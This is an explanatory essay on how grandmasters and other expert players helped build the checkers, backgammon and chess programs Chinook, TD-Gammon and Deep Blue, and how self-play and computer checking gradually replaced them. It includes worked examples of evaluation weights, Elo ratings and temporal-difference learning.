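# How expert players' role in building superhuman game programs declined, and what this suggests for experts who evaluate AI

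## What expert players contributed to game programs

Strong human players did much to build the first programs that could compete with masters at checkers, backgammon and chess. They explained to programmers what makes a position good, chose opening moves, adjusted numbers inside the programs, played test games and judged the results. Experts no longer do much of that work. Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, helped prepare Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Twenty years later, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself.

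AI developers now rely on mathematicians to check proofs that AI models produce, doctors to grade the models' medical answers, and security specialists to probe the models for dangerous abilities. Grandmasters became unnecessary for building chess programs, but their history is an imperfect guide to whether these experts will become unnecessary for judging AI. Grandmasters did several different jobs for chess programs, and those jobs did not all end at the same time or for the same reason. To tell the jobs apart, readers need to know roughly what a game program consists of and where a person's knowledge can enter it.

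### The parts of an engine

An engine is a program that plays a board game. The classical kind has four parts. Search looks ahead through possible moves and replies; *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) compares it to the look-ahead that many human players do in their heads. The evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. The opening book stores moves for the start of the game, and the endgame database lists positions with few pieces and the exact result of each under perfect play.

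In principle, search alone would be enough for perfect chess, but the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out why it is not enough in practice. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) assumes about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, which gives some 10^120 possible continuations from the start. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. An engine therefore has to stop searching at some point and estimate how good the position is. Shannon's estimate was a weighted sum that gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each of certain pawn weaknesses, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The values for pawn weaknesses and available moves were, by Shannon's own account, rough guesses.

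Much can depend on such guesses in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6, a black pawn attacks White's bishop. White can retreat the bishop to a4 or take the knight on c6, and Black then recaptures with a pawn. The trade is even in material, 3 points for 3. But Black now has "doubled" pawns, two on the same file, which cannot defend each other. White has given up one of its two bishops, which are usually worth slightly more as a pair than the sum of their separate values because together they reach squares of both colours.

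Suppose the evaluation function has only three terms, with made-up weights, and counts from White's side:

score = material + 0.5 × bishop pair + 0.3 × doubled pawns

Material is White's total minus Black's. The bishop-pair term is +1 if only White has both bishops and −1 if only Black does. The last term is the number of Black's doubled pawns minus the number of White's, where two pawns on the same file count as one doubled pawn.

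| White's move | Material | Bishop pair | Doubled pawns | Score, pawn weight 0.3 | Score, pawn weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat to a4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take on c6 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Raising one weight from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the engine take the knight instead of retreating, even though the rules and the search stay the same.

These scores already depend on some search. The engine assumes that White will always pick the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest, so it has to include Black's recapture. If it stopped right after White took the knight, the score would show White three points ahead. Shannon therefore wanted the evaluation function applied only to quiet positions, with no exchange in progress. Even then, the score can be misleading. If Black recaptures with the d-pawn, White's knight can take a pawn on e5, and an engine that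 stops there adds a point for White. But Black's queen then goes to d4, where it attacks the knight and another pawn at once, and wins the pawn back. The engine has to look six single moves ahead, counting both sides, to find this.

An engine with an opening book would skip this arithmetic. Masters have studied the position for generations, so the book would list it with a recommended move, which the engine would play from memory. Shannon suggested storing perhaps a few hundred standard openings and did not consider this cheating, since chess masters also memorize openings.

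The doubled pawns matter because of the endgame. If both sides exchange everything except kings and pawns, and also one pair of pawns, White should win because its remaining pawns are healthier, as Max Euwe, a former world champion, judged. That ending still has sixteen pieces on the board, counting pawns, which is far too many for any endgame database, and a search from move four does not reach it either. So the weight on doubled pawns has to take the place of human experience of a position that may be dozens of moves away.

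### Five jobs for an expert

Someone has to supply the terms and weights of a game program's evaluation function, as well as its opening book. Expert players did five jobs for game programs, and the same person often did more than one.

Expert players contributed knowledge by putting into words what makes a position good or bad, such as "doubled pawns are weak," so that programmers could turn it into code. The evaluation function of Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, had 25 weighted components. According to *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996), the programmers arrived at these components only after long discussions with a checkers expert, and the knowledge they added later was subtler and often concerned exceptions to rules already in the program. Putting such knowledge into words is hard because, as Shannon observed, a computer needs an exact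 description with every limitation and special case, while a human reader can pick up a general idea from one or two examples.

Expert players can serve as a source of examples, supplying moves instead of explanations. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes Neurogammon, a backgammon program by the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro that learned from a database of recorded expert games.

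Whoever tunes the weights decides whether a doubled pawn lowers a position's score by 0.3 or 0.6. Chinook had a separate set of weights for each of four phases of the game, and its programmers also settled these in talks with the expert. Tuning affects style as well as strength. Shannon expected high values on positional weaknesses to produce a cautious, positional player, and more intensive study of forced sequences to produce an attacking one.

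A tester looks for flaws, usually by playing against the program. Bill Robertie, a former world backgammon champion, played long sessions against TD-Gammon, Tesauro's later program. The only real problems he found were minor technical errors in the endgame and in the handling of the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes.

Finally, a judge of quality says how good a move or a player is. Kit Woolsey, one of the most respected backgammon analysts of the time, went through dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that its positional judgment was far better than his own. But even in the early 1990s, he relied partly on a computer to make such assessments. For difficult decisions he used "rollouts", in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the results.

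Only some of these jobs need the expert to be present. The checkers expert who talked with Chinook's programmers could answer questions and object to a bad rule, while the players in Neurogammon's database contributed only the games they had played. Most of the 60,000 positions in Chinook's opening library came from published checkers literature, and computer verification led to hundreds of corrections, including refutations of some major lines of play. Grandmasters assisted the Deep Blue team, which also used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.

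A game program can still need experts when the team building it has none, because it may depend on the recorded games of thousands of strong players. These records are easy to copy, but they cover only the situations that players got into, and they don't show why a move was good. Removing experts from a project and removing human expertise from its program are separate steps, which in some games happened many years apart.

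### Learning from examples and learning from results

Supervised learning is the usual way to put recorded expertise into a program. It trains a network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to reproduce labelled examples. In games, the label is usually the move a person made. For each of many positions, the training procedure compares the network's choice with the expert's and changes the numbers slightly to bring the two closer together. Tesauro calls the label a "teacher signal", which gives the correct output for every input.

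The teachers can be wrong, however, and the network will then learn their mistakes. Tesauro wrote that over the previous 20 years, backgammon experts had come to reject many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously.

In self-play, a program learns without teachers by playing against itself or its earlier versions, and the only outside information is the result of each game. TD-Gammon's network started with random numbers and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game between people. A win after that many moves does not show which of them helped. Tesauro's method handled this by comparing successive predictions of the result. After each move, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its estimate for the previous position closer to its estimate for the new one. At the end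 of the game, it moved the last estimate closer to the actual result. Over many games, these adjustments carried information about winning and losing back from the final positions to the opening.

All of this needs an outcome signal, meaning an automatic and reliable indication of success. The rules of backgammon provide one, since it takes no expert to see that a player has moved every checker off the board. In mathematics, computer checking provides one for at least the correctness of a proof. Medical advice is harder to judge this way, because a patient's recovery may come months later and may have nothing to do with the advice.

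Tesauro pointed out that games have another advantage because a computer can simulate them completely and so generate unlimited practice. A program that trades on financial markets, by contrast, might have only a fixed amount of historical data. A field can therefore differ from backgammon by having no dependable results to learn from or by having too few.

Where a good outcome signal exists, it most directly affects the expert's roles in supplying examples and tuning weights. If a computer can play two versions of the evaluation function against each other thousands of times, there is little reason to ask a grandmaster whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.6. Shannon had already considered a higher-level program that would vary the weights and keep those that won most often, but he thought the methods known in 1950 were impractical. The signal's effect on the expert's role as tester is less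 clear, because a flaw that never comes up in the games doesn't affect the results.

### Measuring strength

Game results also provide a common scale of strength. The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives every player a rating. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) defines the expected score, E, as the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. For a rating lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so E is 1/(1 + 0.562), or about 0.64. Over 100 games, that gives an expected total score of 64, which could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 draws. For a rating lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which matches the ten-to-one odds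 that *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) derives from the same formula.

A lead of 2 rating points gives 10^(−0.005), about 0.989, and an expected score of 0.503. This edge is less than a third of a point per 100 games, too small for anyone to notice by watching. If no games were drawn, it would take roughly 120,000 games for the standard error of the average score to fall to half the edge. Draws reduce that number, but not to anything a person could play. Engines can play that many games, so they can test for small improvements that grandmasters could never have judged.

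The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating from a list of engines that play only one another is therefore not directly comparable to a human grandmaster's.

### What "superhuman" leaves open

A program is superhuman at a game if it would score well above half against the strongest human players in ordinary games. A single win is not enough to show this. In 1962, a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel won one game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master, and the press reported that computers had solved checkers. Nealy had never reached master level and had made a trivial mistake in the game. A year later, he won a match against the program without losing a game.

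Schaeffer and Lake distinguished this "public" solution of checkers from practical and provable solutions. A game is solved practically when a program is better than all humans without being perfect, so superhuman strength is a practical solution. A game is solved provably when somebody has established the result of perfect play and a way to achieve it. By 1996 Chinook had lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, most of them grandmasters. In each of its rare losses, the opponent got it out of its opening library early and into a position whose consequences lay more than about 25 single moves ahead, which Chinook lacked the knowledge to play. Only the very best players could exploit this weakness, and only occasionally, so it made very little difference to the overall score.

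Self-play can leave another kind of gap. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program that trains against itself may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a horrible strategy that still gives consistent results within that range. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. The program's own games would not reveal the problem, since both players share it. An opponent who plays differently might find it, even without being the stronger player.

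## Checkers and backgammon in the early 1990s: Chinook and TD-Gammon

Chinook and TD-Gammon reached world-class strength within a few years of each other, but their developers drew opposite conclusions about how useful experts were. The Chinook team, led by Jonathan Schaeffer, wanted an adviser who was better at checkers than the one it had. Gerald Tesauro, who developed TD-Gammon, found that a backgammon network learned more from its own games than from an expert's moves. But the experts' role was shrinking in checkers too, where Chinook had begun to correct their books.

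### Norman Treloar's checkers knowledge

Norman Treloar designed Chinook's checkers knowledge and went through its opening book by hand, looking for mistakes and gaps. In *Man Versus Machine*, an account of the program's 1992 match against world champion Marion Tinsley, Schaeffer credits Treloar with the biggest contribution of anyone on the team. Schaeffer was not a checkers player and depended on Chinook's scores to know who was winning.

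The program needed this knowledge because its search did not look far enough ahead. Tinsley, who had lost only five games since 1950, won the one decisive game of an exhibition match against Chinook in 1990. Schaeffer recounts in *Checkers*, written before the 1992 match, that Tinsley saw a clear win after the program's tenth move. Chinook's scores did not show trouble until 34 single moves later. It was searching 15 to 20 single moves ahead, so a warning at the tenth move would have had to come from the evaluation function.

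The team tried to program some of this knowledge during the 1992 match. After Chinook lost game 5, the programmers realized that it underrated the danger to "loose men", checkers that an enemy king can attack from behind. It nearly lost game 7 for the same reason. They wrote new code in the evenings and tested it overnight. The tests showed that the code did no harm, but they didn't show that it helped. The team added it to Chinook anyway before game 13. Chinook won game 14, in which the new knowledge could have mattered, and Schaeffer wondered whether it had.

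The team wanted a computer to set the weights in Chinook's evaluation function. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Schaeffer and a colleague, Paul Lu, tried in 1990 to use the method of Deep Thought, the chess machine that preceded Deep Blue, which adjusted the weights so that the program favoured moves experts had played. The resulting weights were not as good as the ones they had set by hand. The team also tried linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms, which breed new sets of weights from successful old ones. In 1996 the team reported that none of these could compete with hand tuning in checkers, although some had worked in Othello and backgammon. It also said it never wanted to tune an evaluation function by hand again.

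Mistakes in hand-written knowledge were also hard to see. A search compares thousands of positions and passes up only the best score, so a wrong score usually has no effect on the move. When the team tested every component separately after the 1992 match, it found glaring errors in the code and important gaps, some of which had probably been there for years. In a 1994 match against Don Lafferty, probably the second-best human player, Chinook lost a game because somebody had typed "and" instead of "or" in a piece of checkers knowledge while fixing another bug. A researcher at another company, who was using the code for his own work, found the error two months later.

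The programmers abandoned the attempt to write a general rule for the "two-for-one", in which a player gives up one checker and then captures two with a double jump. This tactic was involved in about half of the evaluation function's gross tactical errors. A person can spot it easily, but a rule had to consider 28 of the 32 squares and had too many exceptions. The team instead listed eight million simplified cases and had the computer search each one to see whether the trick worked. The resulting table, together with a few extra patterns, cut major errors by about 75 percent.

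### Corrections to the checkers literature

Chinook's opening book was its biggest weakness in 1992. Opening mistakes led to three of its four losses to Tinsley, and the fourth was a forfeit. One of the weak lines came from a manual, Richard Fortman's *Basic Checkers*.

For the 1994 rematch, the team acquired the opening database of Martin Bryant, who had written the commercial checkers program Colossus. Bryant had used Colossus to check many of the published moves in the database. Chinook then spent several months rechecking every position, searching at least 19 single moves ahead and consulting its endgame databases. This led to hundreds of corrections, usually to endings that a human author had misjudged. In most cases, one side had missed a move that would have saved the draw.

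The same check flagged more than 2,000 potential "cooks", new or forgotten moves that might surprise an opponent. People assessed them all by hand and kept fewer than 100 for further study. They had to estimate how likely each move was to come up against Tinsley and what the surprise might gain, which Chinook's scores did not measure. About 30 of the moves they chose led only to a draw with correct play, but might provoke a mistake. Two days before a 1995 match against Lafferty, the team added an old move that no grandmaster had used for over 50 years. It started the only decisive game of the 32 in the match.

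Experts had done a different job earlier in the project. In *Checkers*, Schaeffer wrote that a grandmaster had to approve every new opening move before Chinook could play it in a tournament, and that opening work had taken more than 75 percent of the team's time over six months. He also argued that a stronger program needed a stronger consultant, preferably a full-time one from the world's top ten.

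No consultant could have matched Chinook's databases in the endgame. By 1994 they held exact results for 148 billion positions, and they overturned several long-held views about standard endings. At that year's US championship, officials used them to settle a game between Tinsley and the grandmaster Elbert Lowder. Tinsley was still trying to win, but the database listed the position as a draw. The Chinook team believed this was the first time a computer had decided the result of a world champion's game, in checkers or any other game.

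After the 1992 match, however, the team found errors in some of the databases, and Chinook's draw in the first game had depended on the wrong values. People would have had trouble noticing this during the game because they could not reliably judge these endings.

Many good players could not judge the middle of the game either. When Chinook played a new opening move in game 2 of the 1992 match, experts in the audience called it ugly and one well-known player thought the program was lost. Tinsley disagreed, and said afterwards that at one point he had found the only move to avoid losing. When Tinsley resigned game 8, most of the audience thought the handshake meant a draw. After he lost game 14, several experienced masters hurried to the board to congratulate him on a draw. Ordinary masters could no longer evaluate Chinook's play, but Tinsley could still explain where the program went wrong.

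### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each around a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a single enemy checker, called a blot, hits it and sends it back to the start. Each turn has 21 possible rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so the number of continuations grows several hundredfold with every turn. Deep search was therefore impractical, so a program's strength depended mostly on its evaluation function.

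TD-Gammon's evaluation function was a neural network, and Tesauro's method of moving each of its estimates closer to the next one is called temporal-difference learning. After each move, the training procedure changes the network's weights, w, by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + … )

Yₜ is the network's estimate for position t, for example the probability that White will win. The first bracket is positive if White's chances look better after the move than before it. The learning rate, α, is a small number that keeps any single game from changing the weights too much. The gradient, ∇Yₜ, measures how strongly each weight affects the estimate for position t, so the procedure changes the most influential weights the most. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the correction goes to earlier positions. Each position counts λ times as much as the one after it.

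Suppose a tiny network has a single weight, w = 0.5, and estimates White's chances as w times x, where x describes White's lead in the race. In the first three positions of a game, x is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4. The estimates for the second and third positions are therefore 0.50 and 0.70. In this network the gradient is simply x. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the settings that Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used for backgammon, the change after the third position is

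Δw = 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.50) × (1.0 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.031

The weight rises to 0.531, which raises the estimate for the second position from 0.50 to 0.53 and the estimate for the first from 0.40 to 0.42. With λ = 0, the first position would not have counted and the weight would have risen by only 0.020.

If White had won immediately after the second position, the actual result, 1, would have replaced the next estimate. The first bracket would then have been 1 − 0.50, and the weight would have risen by 0.078.

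Theory gave little reason to expect this to work in backgammon. Mathematicians had proved that the method finds the correct predictions, but only for much simpler networks that were not also choosing the moves. Tesauro trained a network on complete games only as a baseline for more sensible approaches, and was surprised by how much it learned.

### Expert moves against self-play

Tesauro had previously trained networks on his own moves as an expert player. The examples in his *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* came from 400 games in which he played both sides. For each position, the network learned to rank the move he chose above every other legal move. This suited the expert better than an earlier method that required a score for each move, because experts do not usually think in scores. The trained networks won about 42 percent of their games against him.

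Neurogammon also learned from expert data. Besides the bare position, its input included "features", calculations based on concepts that backgammon experts use. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program won all five of its matches at the Olympiad in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament.

To compare the two ways of learning, Tesauro trained identical networks whose only input was the raw board, meaning the number of checkers on each point. One group learned by self-play and the other from more than 15,000 positions with an expert's moves. Each network then played 10,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program that human experts would beat about 75 percent of the time. The table shows the best results alongside those of two programs that also had the features. Tesauro's conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal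 Difference Learning* gives the figure for self-play with features.

| Learned from | Wins against Gammontool, raw board | Wins against Gammontool, with expert-designed features |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's moves | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

The best self-play network with raw board input had 40 hidden units, the intermediate nodes between input and output. It trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It beat the best expert-trained network with the same input by 55 percent to 45, and it tied Neurogammon over 10,000 games. Self-play had made up for the lack of the expert's moves and concepts.

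The concepts were still useful. The self-play network that had them as input features won nearly 60 percent of its games against Neurogammon. It is unclear how much the features contributed, because the network also had twice as many hidden units and trained for over 300,000 games. But every numbered version of TD-Gammon used the features, so the program that played against world champions had learned from its own games with input that a person had partly designed.

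The comparison is also limited as evidence about expert teaching, because the examples apparently reflected the style of a single player. A large collection of world champions' moves might have produced a stronger network.

Judging the networks by how often they agreed with an expert would have ranked the two training methods in the wrong order. On 500 test positions, the expert-trained networks chose the expert's move more often than the self-play networks did, even though they won fewer games. Tesauro pointed out that such a test favours a network that has learned its teacher's errors and arbitrary preferences. A network can also imitate an expert well enough to reach a difficult position but not well enough to play it. The expert's style relied on blocking the opponent, which often led to complicated positions that the expert-trained network misjudged. The self-play networks tended to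 run and attack, and they had at least practised the positions that resulted.

### From teachers to judges

By the time TD-Gammon was ready to play strong opponents, experts mainly tested it and judged its moves. Tesauro reported the following results. Points reflect the stakes, so a single game can be worth more than one point.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Program's net result | Average per game |
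|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 points | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point | −0.03 |

Magriel, like Robertie, was a former world champion, and Davis was ranked eleventh in the world. Version 2.0 had trained for much longer than 1.0 and could also search two single moves ahead.

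Robertie concluded that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players. The score over 40 games was too imprecise to support that estimate on its own. Every game changes the score by at least one point, so if the games are roughly even, the standard error of the average is at least 0.16 points. Robertie must have relied largely on the quality of individual moves, so at this stage his judgment added information that the results did not contain.

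But rollouts, which measure a move by the results of thousands of simulated games, were starting to replace that kind of judgment. One of the first habits experts gave up as a result was an opening play called slotting. For 30 years, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The checker was likely to be hit there, but if the opponent missed, the player could quickly build a strong position.

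A 1992 article by Robertie included a TD-Gammon rollout in which slotting did worse than "splitting", which uses the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest back. The self-play networks, trained without human games, had already come to rate splitting higher. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

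Another rollout contradicted Robertie's judgment. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that Robertie and two other world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose to play half of the roll differently. Its rollout rated this play nearly a tenth of a point better, and most experts accepted the result.

The evidence is weaker for Sylvester's position than for slotting, where people had tested the new move in tournaments. TD-Gammon itself played the rollout games that were supposed to check its choice. Tesauro acknowledged that an imperfect program could give misleading rollouts, but experts had found that even an intermediate program gave reliable results for most ordinary moves, though not for decisions about doubling the stakes. Unlike a checkers database, which gives an exact result, a rollout gives an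 estimate that depends partly on who is playing.

Imperfect evaluations can still identify the best move, partly because their errors often cancel when moves are compared. TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. But the positions a player can reach with one roll are similar, so the network's errors on them tended to be about the same. Tesauro gave an example of two moves with true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. Estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 would be very accurate but lead the network to choose the wrong move. It would choose the right move with estimates of 0.719 and 0.621, even though both are far off.

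### Why dice helped self-play

Tesauro attributed much of TD-Gammon's success to the dice. They kept the program from practising only a narrow range of positions, and they help ensure that games end. Backgammon checkers also move only forward unless they are hit, so even random players finish eventually. In a game without dice, random players might repeat the same moves forever, and the network would never receive a result. Dice also make the chance of winning, which the network has to learn, vary more smoothly between similar positions. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes that chance only slightly, whereas a small change in a chess position can turn a win into a loss.

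Another advantage of backgammon is that simple rules such as "avoid blots" are enough to play better than a typical beginner. TD-Gammon's networks learned such rules in their first few thousand games and learned the exceptions later. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, so Tesauro expected simple rules to provide a much worse start.

Earlier work on checkers and Go fits this account. Arthur Samuel's checkers program needed both features designed with experts' help and a fixed intermediate goal of winning material. In Go, *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions Via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) reports that plain networks trained only by self-play did far worse than networks whose structure matched the board and whose training exposed them to competent play, though nobody had labelled the moves in that play as good or bad. Self-play without human games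 succeeded in Go only with AlphaGo's successors.

Chess players helped another program in a similar way. *KnightCap* describes a chess program that combined temporal-difference learning with search and played on a public internet server. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. The developers thought it improved mainly because it learned from games against other players rather than against itself. These opponents gave the program varied positions to learn from, as dice do in backgammon, but did not explain anything or provide moves to copy.

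Temporal-difference learning soon worked in checkers too, even though the game has no dice. *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* (Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila, 2001) reported that the method could compete with the weights that people had tuned for Chinook over five years. The Chinook team's earlier verdict on automatic tuning had held for five years. Silver's *Temporal difference search* (2012) lists checkers, backgammon and chess as games in which temporal-difference learning from self-play reached human master level. The new method replaced people in setting the weights, but people had still decided which features of a checkers position to weight.

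## Deep Blue and its grandmasters, 1996 to 1997

Deep Blue's developers worked at the same IBM research centre as Gerald Tesauro, but they relied on human experts much more than he did. Deep Blue lost a six-game match to Garry Kasparov by 4 to 2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Between the matches, the team doubled the machine's speed and reworked its chess knowledge with the help of grandmasters. Both changes probably made it stronger, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

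### The team and its advisers

Grandmasters had little time to help before the first match. As Chabris recounts in *The Last Human Champion?*, three leading American grandmasters played secret training matches against a prototype, and IBM soon hired the only one who won, Joel Benjamin. He had two months. His practice games revealed more possible improvements than the programmers had time to make, and he said they had only begun to teach the machine about chess. Three weeks after Deep Blue lost, Murray Campbell, the team's strongest chess player, speculated in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the team could have won with ten grandmasters for two years, the biggest machines and hundreds of millions of dollars.

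IBM hired grandmaster Joel Benjamin full time in August 1996 to help prepare Deep Blue for the rematch. US Chess' *GM Joel Benjamin* describes this as his first nine-to-five job. Nick de Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas joined him for the last two months to work on the openings, according to the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997).

Campbell programmed the evaluation function and worked with Benjamin on the opening book (Computer History Museum, *Murray Campbell, Deep Blue Team Member*, 1997). Joseph Hoane wrote much of the other software and helped turn Benjamin's observations into code. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chess chips. In a later talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he described taking evaluation terms from chess books and adding others to deal with known weaknesses of computers. Hsu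 (1999) explains in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that this was enough because software could change the weight of each positional feature separately. He needed to know only whether a feature was important, and other people could decide how much it should count.

### From a misjudged position to a new weight

On a working day, Benjamin played one position after another against the machine and filled notebooks with those it misjudged. The grandmasters and programmers then tried together to identify the exact weakness and decide whether they could fix it, as Campbell recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. In the early stages, Campbell played chess well enough to spot a problem himself and suggest a solution that would not create many others. But he found that a match against the world champion required much more specific knowledge of the game.

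Hoane called the work "a problem of articulation". Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, had met the same problem while helping to develop Fritz, a commercial chess program. He once showed the grandmaster Walter Browne a position in which both sides had the same pieces and controlled the same number of squares. Browne said White was winning because it controlled more space. When Friedel counted the squares for him, Browne replied that some of them were not important. Two years later Friedel showed the position to Max Euwe, the former world champion, who gave the same verdict and explanation. Neither player had given Friedel a rule for deciding which squares were important.

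The Deep Blue team also tried to adapt Flash, a program that detects similarities in genetic patterns, to find grandmaster games that resembled the position on the board. The machine could then perhaps have applied the grandmaster's reasoning without anyone having to explain it. The attempt failed because moving one piece by one square can transform a chess position, and the team could not define what made two positions similar.

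The team had fewer ways to correct a weakness if Benjamin found it after the chips were made. If the chip already recognized the relevant pattern but gave it the wrong value, the programmers could change a weight, as they did between games in the match. If the chip did not recognize the pattern, Hsu had to add it to the design before the factory made the chips, and the design was already at a late stage when Benjamin arrived. Once the chips were made, the programmers had to approximate the missing idea with patterns that the chip did recognize. Hsu had left a connection for an external circuit that could recognize new patterns, but the team did not use it in the match.

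After the first match, Hoane had complained that grandmasters did not give the team their best unless money was at stake. Benjamin's practice games also avoided this problem, because he was a salaried adviser looking for mistakes and did not have to beat the machine to be useful.

### Eight thousand patterns

Deep Blue's evaluation function was a weighted sum, like Shannon's in 1950, but with far more terms. According to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001), the chip recognized roughly 8,000 patterns, up from about 6,400 in the 1996 version. The team added some of the new patterns to address problems it had seen in the first match or in test games against Benjamin. The team could set 8,150 parameters in the evaluation function, and people created or tuned most of its features and weights by hand.

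The simplest patterns were a particular piece on a particular square. King safety was among the most complicated. Castling usually moves the king to safety behind pawns on one side of the board. Before a king had castled, the chip calculated how safe it would be on each side and in the centre, then took a weighted average of the three values. The weights depended partly on how easily the king could still castle. A program on the team's supercomputer set the values of the patterns before each search. The chip adjusted some of them during the search because, for example, an exposed king matters less after most of the attacking pieces have left the board.

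Adding a rule to a software engine slows down its search, and may weaken the engine even if the rule is correct. Deep Blue's chips evaluated many patterns in parallel, so an extra pattern took up space on the chip but added little or no time to the search. The team could therefore accept far more of Benjamin's suggestions than the developers of a commercial program could have. The difficulty was choosing values for so many patterns.

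### Rooks that wait for a file to open

Rooks move in straight lines and are strongest on open files, the columns of the board without pawns. Benjamin noticed that whenever Deep Blue could open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns, it did so too early. A grandmaster would often put the rooks on the file first and open it later, when the opponent could do least about it. Benjamin concluded that Deep Blue should score a rook higher for standing on such a file even before the exchange.

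The "rooks on files" table in Deep Blue's evaluation function expressed this idea in numbers. The chip chose an entry for each rook based on which pawns stood on the file and how permanent they were, how far up the board the rook was, and whether its square was safe. Most entries were a weighted average of the rook's value on a completely open file and its value on a completely closed one. The open-file value got more weight when the pawns in front of the rook could disappear more easily. Rooks on unsafe squares got a lower value.

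The chip also treated some pawns as semi-transparent. If a pawn in front of the rook could be exchanged for an enemy pawn, the chip looked up the rook's value again as if the pawn were gone, and added half of that value to the score. For example, if a rook were worth 2 points behind its own pawn and 20 points on the open file (made-up numbers, in hundredths of a pawn), the chip would add 10 points.

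| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rook behind a pawn that can exchange itself | 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Rook after the exchange | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from exchanging now | 18 | 8 |

Without the rule, the engine gains 18 points by exchanging at once, so it will wait only if another move is worth more. With the rule, it gains only 8, so a smaller gain from another move is enough to make it wait. The rule also affects where the engine puts its other rook. If that rook is worth 6 points on its current file, moving it behind the pawn loses 4 points without the rule but gains 6 with it.

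Game 2 of the rematch contained this kind of position. The game began with the Ruy Lopez, and on move 19 Deep Blue, playing White, advanced its a-pawn to a4, where it could take a black pawn on b5. By move 25 both white rooks stood on the a-file behind the pawn. Deep Blue did not exchange the pawns until move 36, and it then controlled the open file. Kasparov resigned nine moves later. Campbell and colleagues called the semi-transparent pawn rule critically important in this game.

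Benjamin's advice about rooks can be traced from a flaw he noticed in practice, to a rule on the chip, to moves in a game that Deep Blue won. Few other pieces of expert advice to Deep Blue can be traced so clearly. But nobody has shown that Deep Blue would have lost or drawn the game without the rule.

### Two opening books

Benjamin was the main author of Deep Blue's opening book, with help from the other three grandmasters. They made it by hand, and it contained only about 4,000 positions. Deep Blue checked every one overnight. The grandmasters preferred openings that led to positions the machine played well, rather than simply choosing those they thought best in general. Before each game the team picked one of several prepared repertoires and could add last-minute changes in a small separate book.

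Outside these 4,000 positions, Deep Blue could consult an "extended book", which a computer had compiled from the team's database of 700,000 grandmaster games. The book covered several million positions from the first 30 or so moves, and gave a bonus or penalty to the moves that people had played in each. A move earned a higher bonus if grandmasters had played it often, recently and successfully, if the players were strong, or if commentators had marked it as good. The largest bonuses were about half a pawn.

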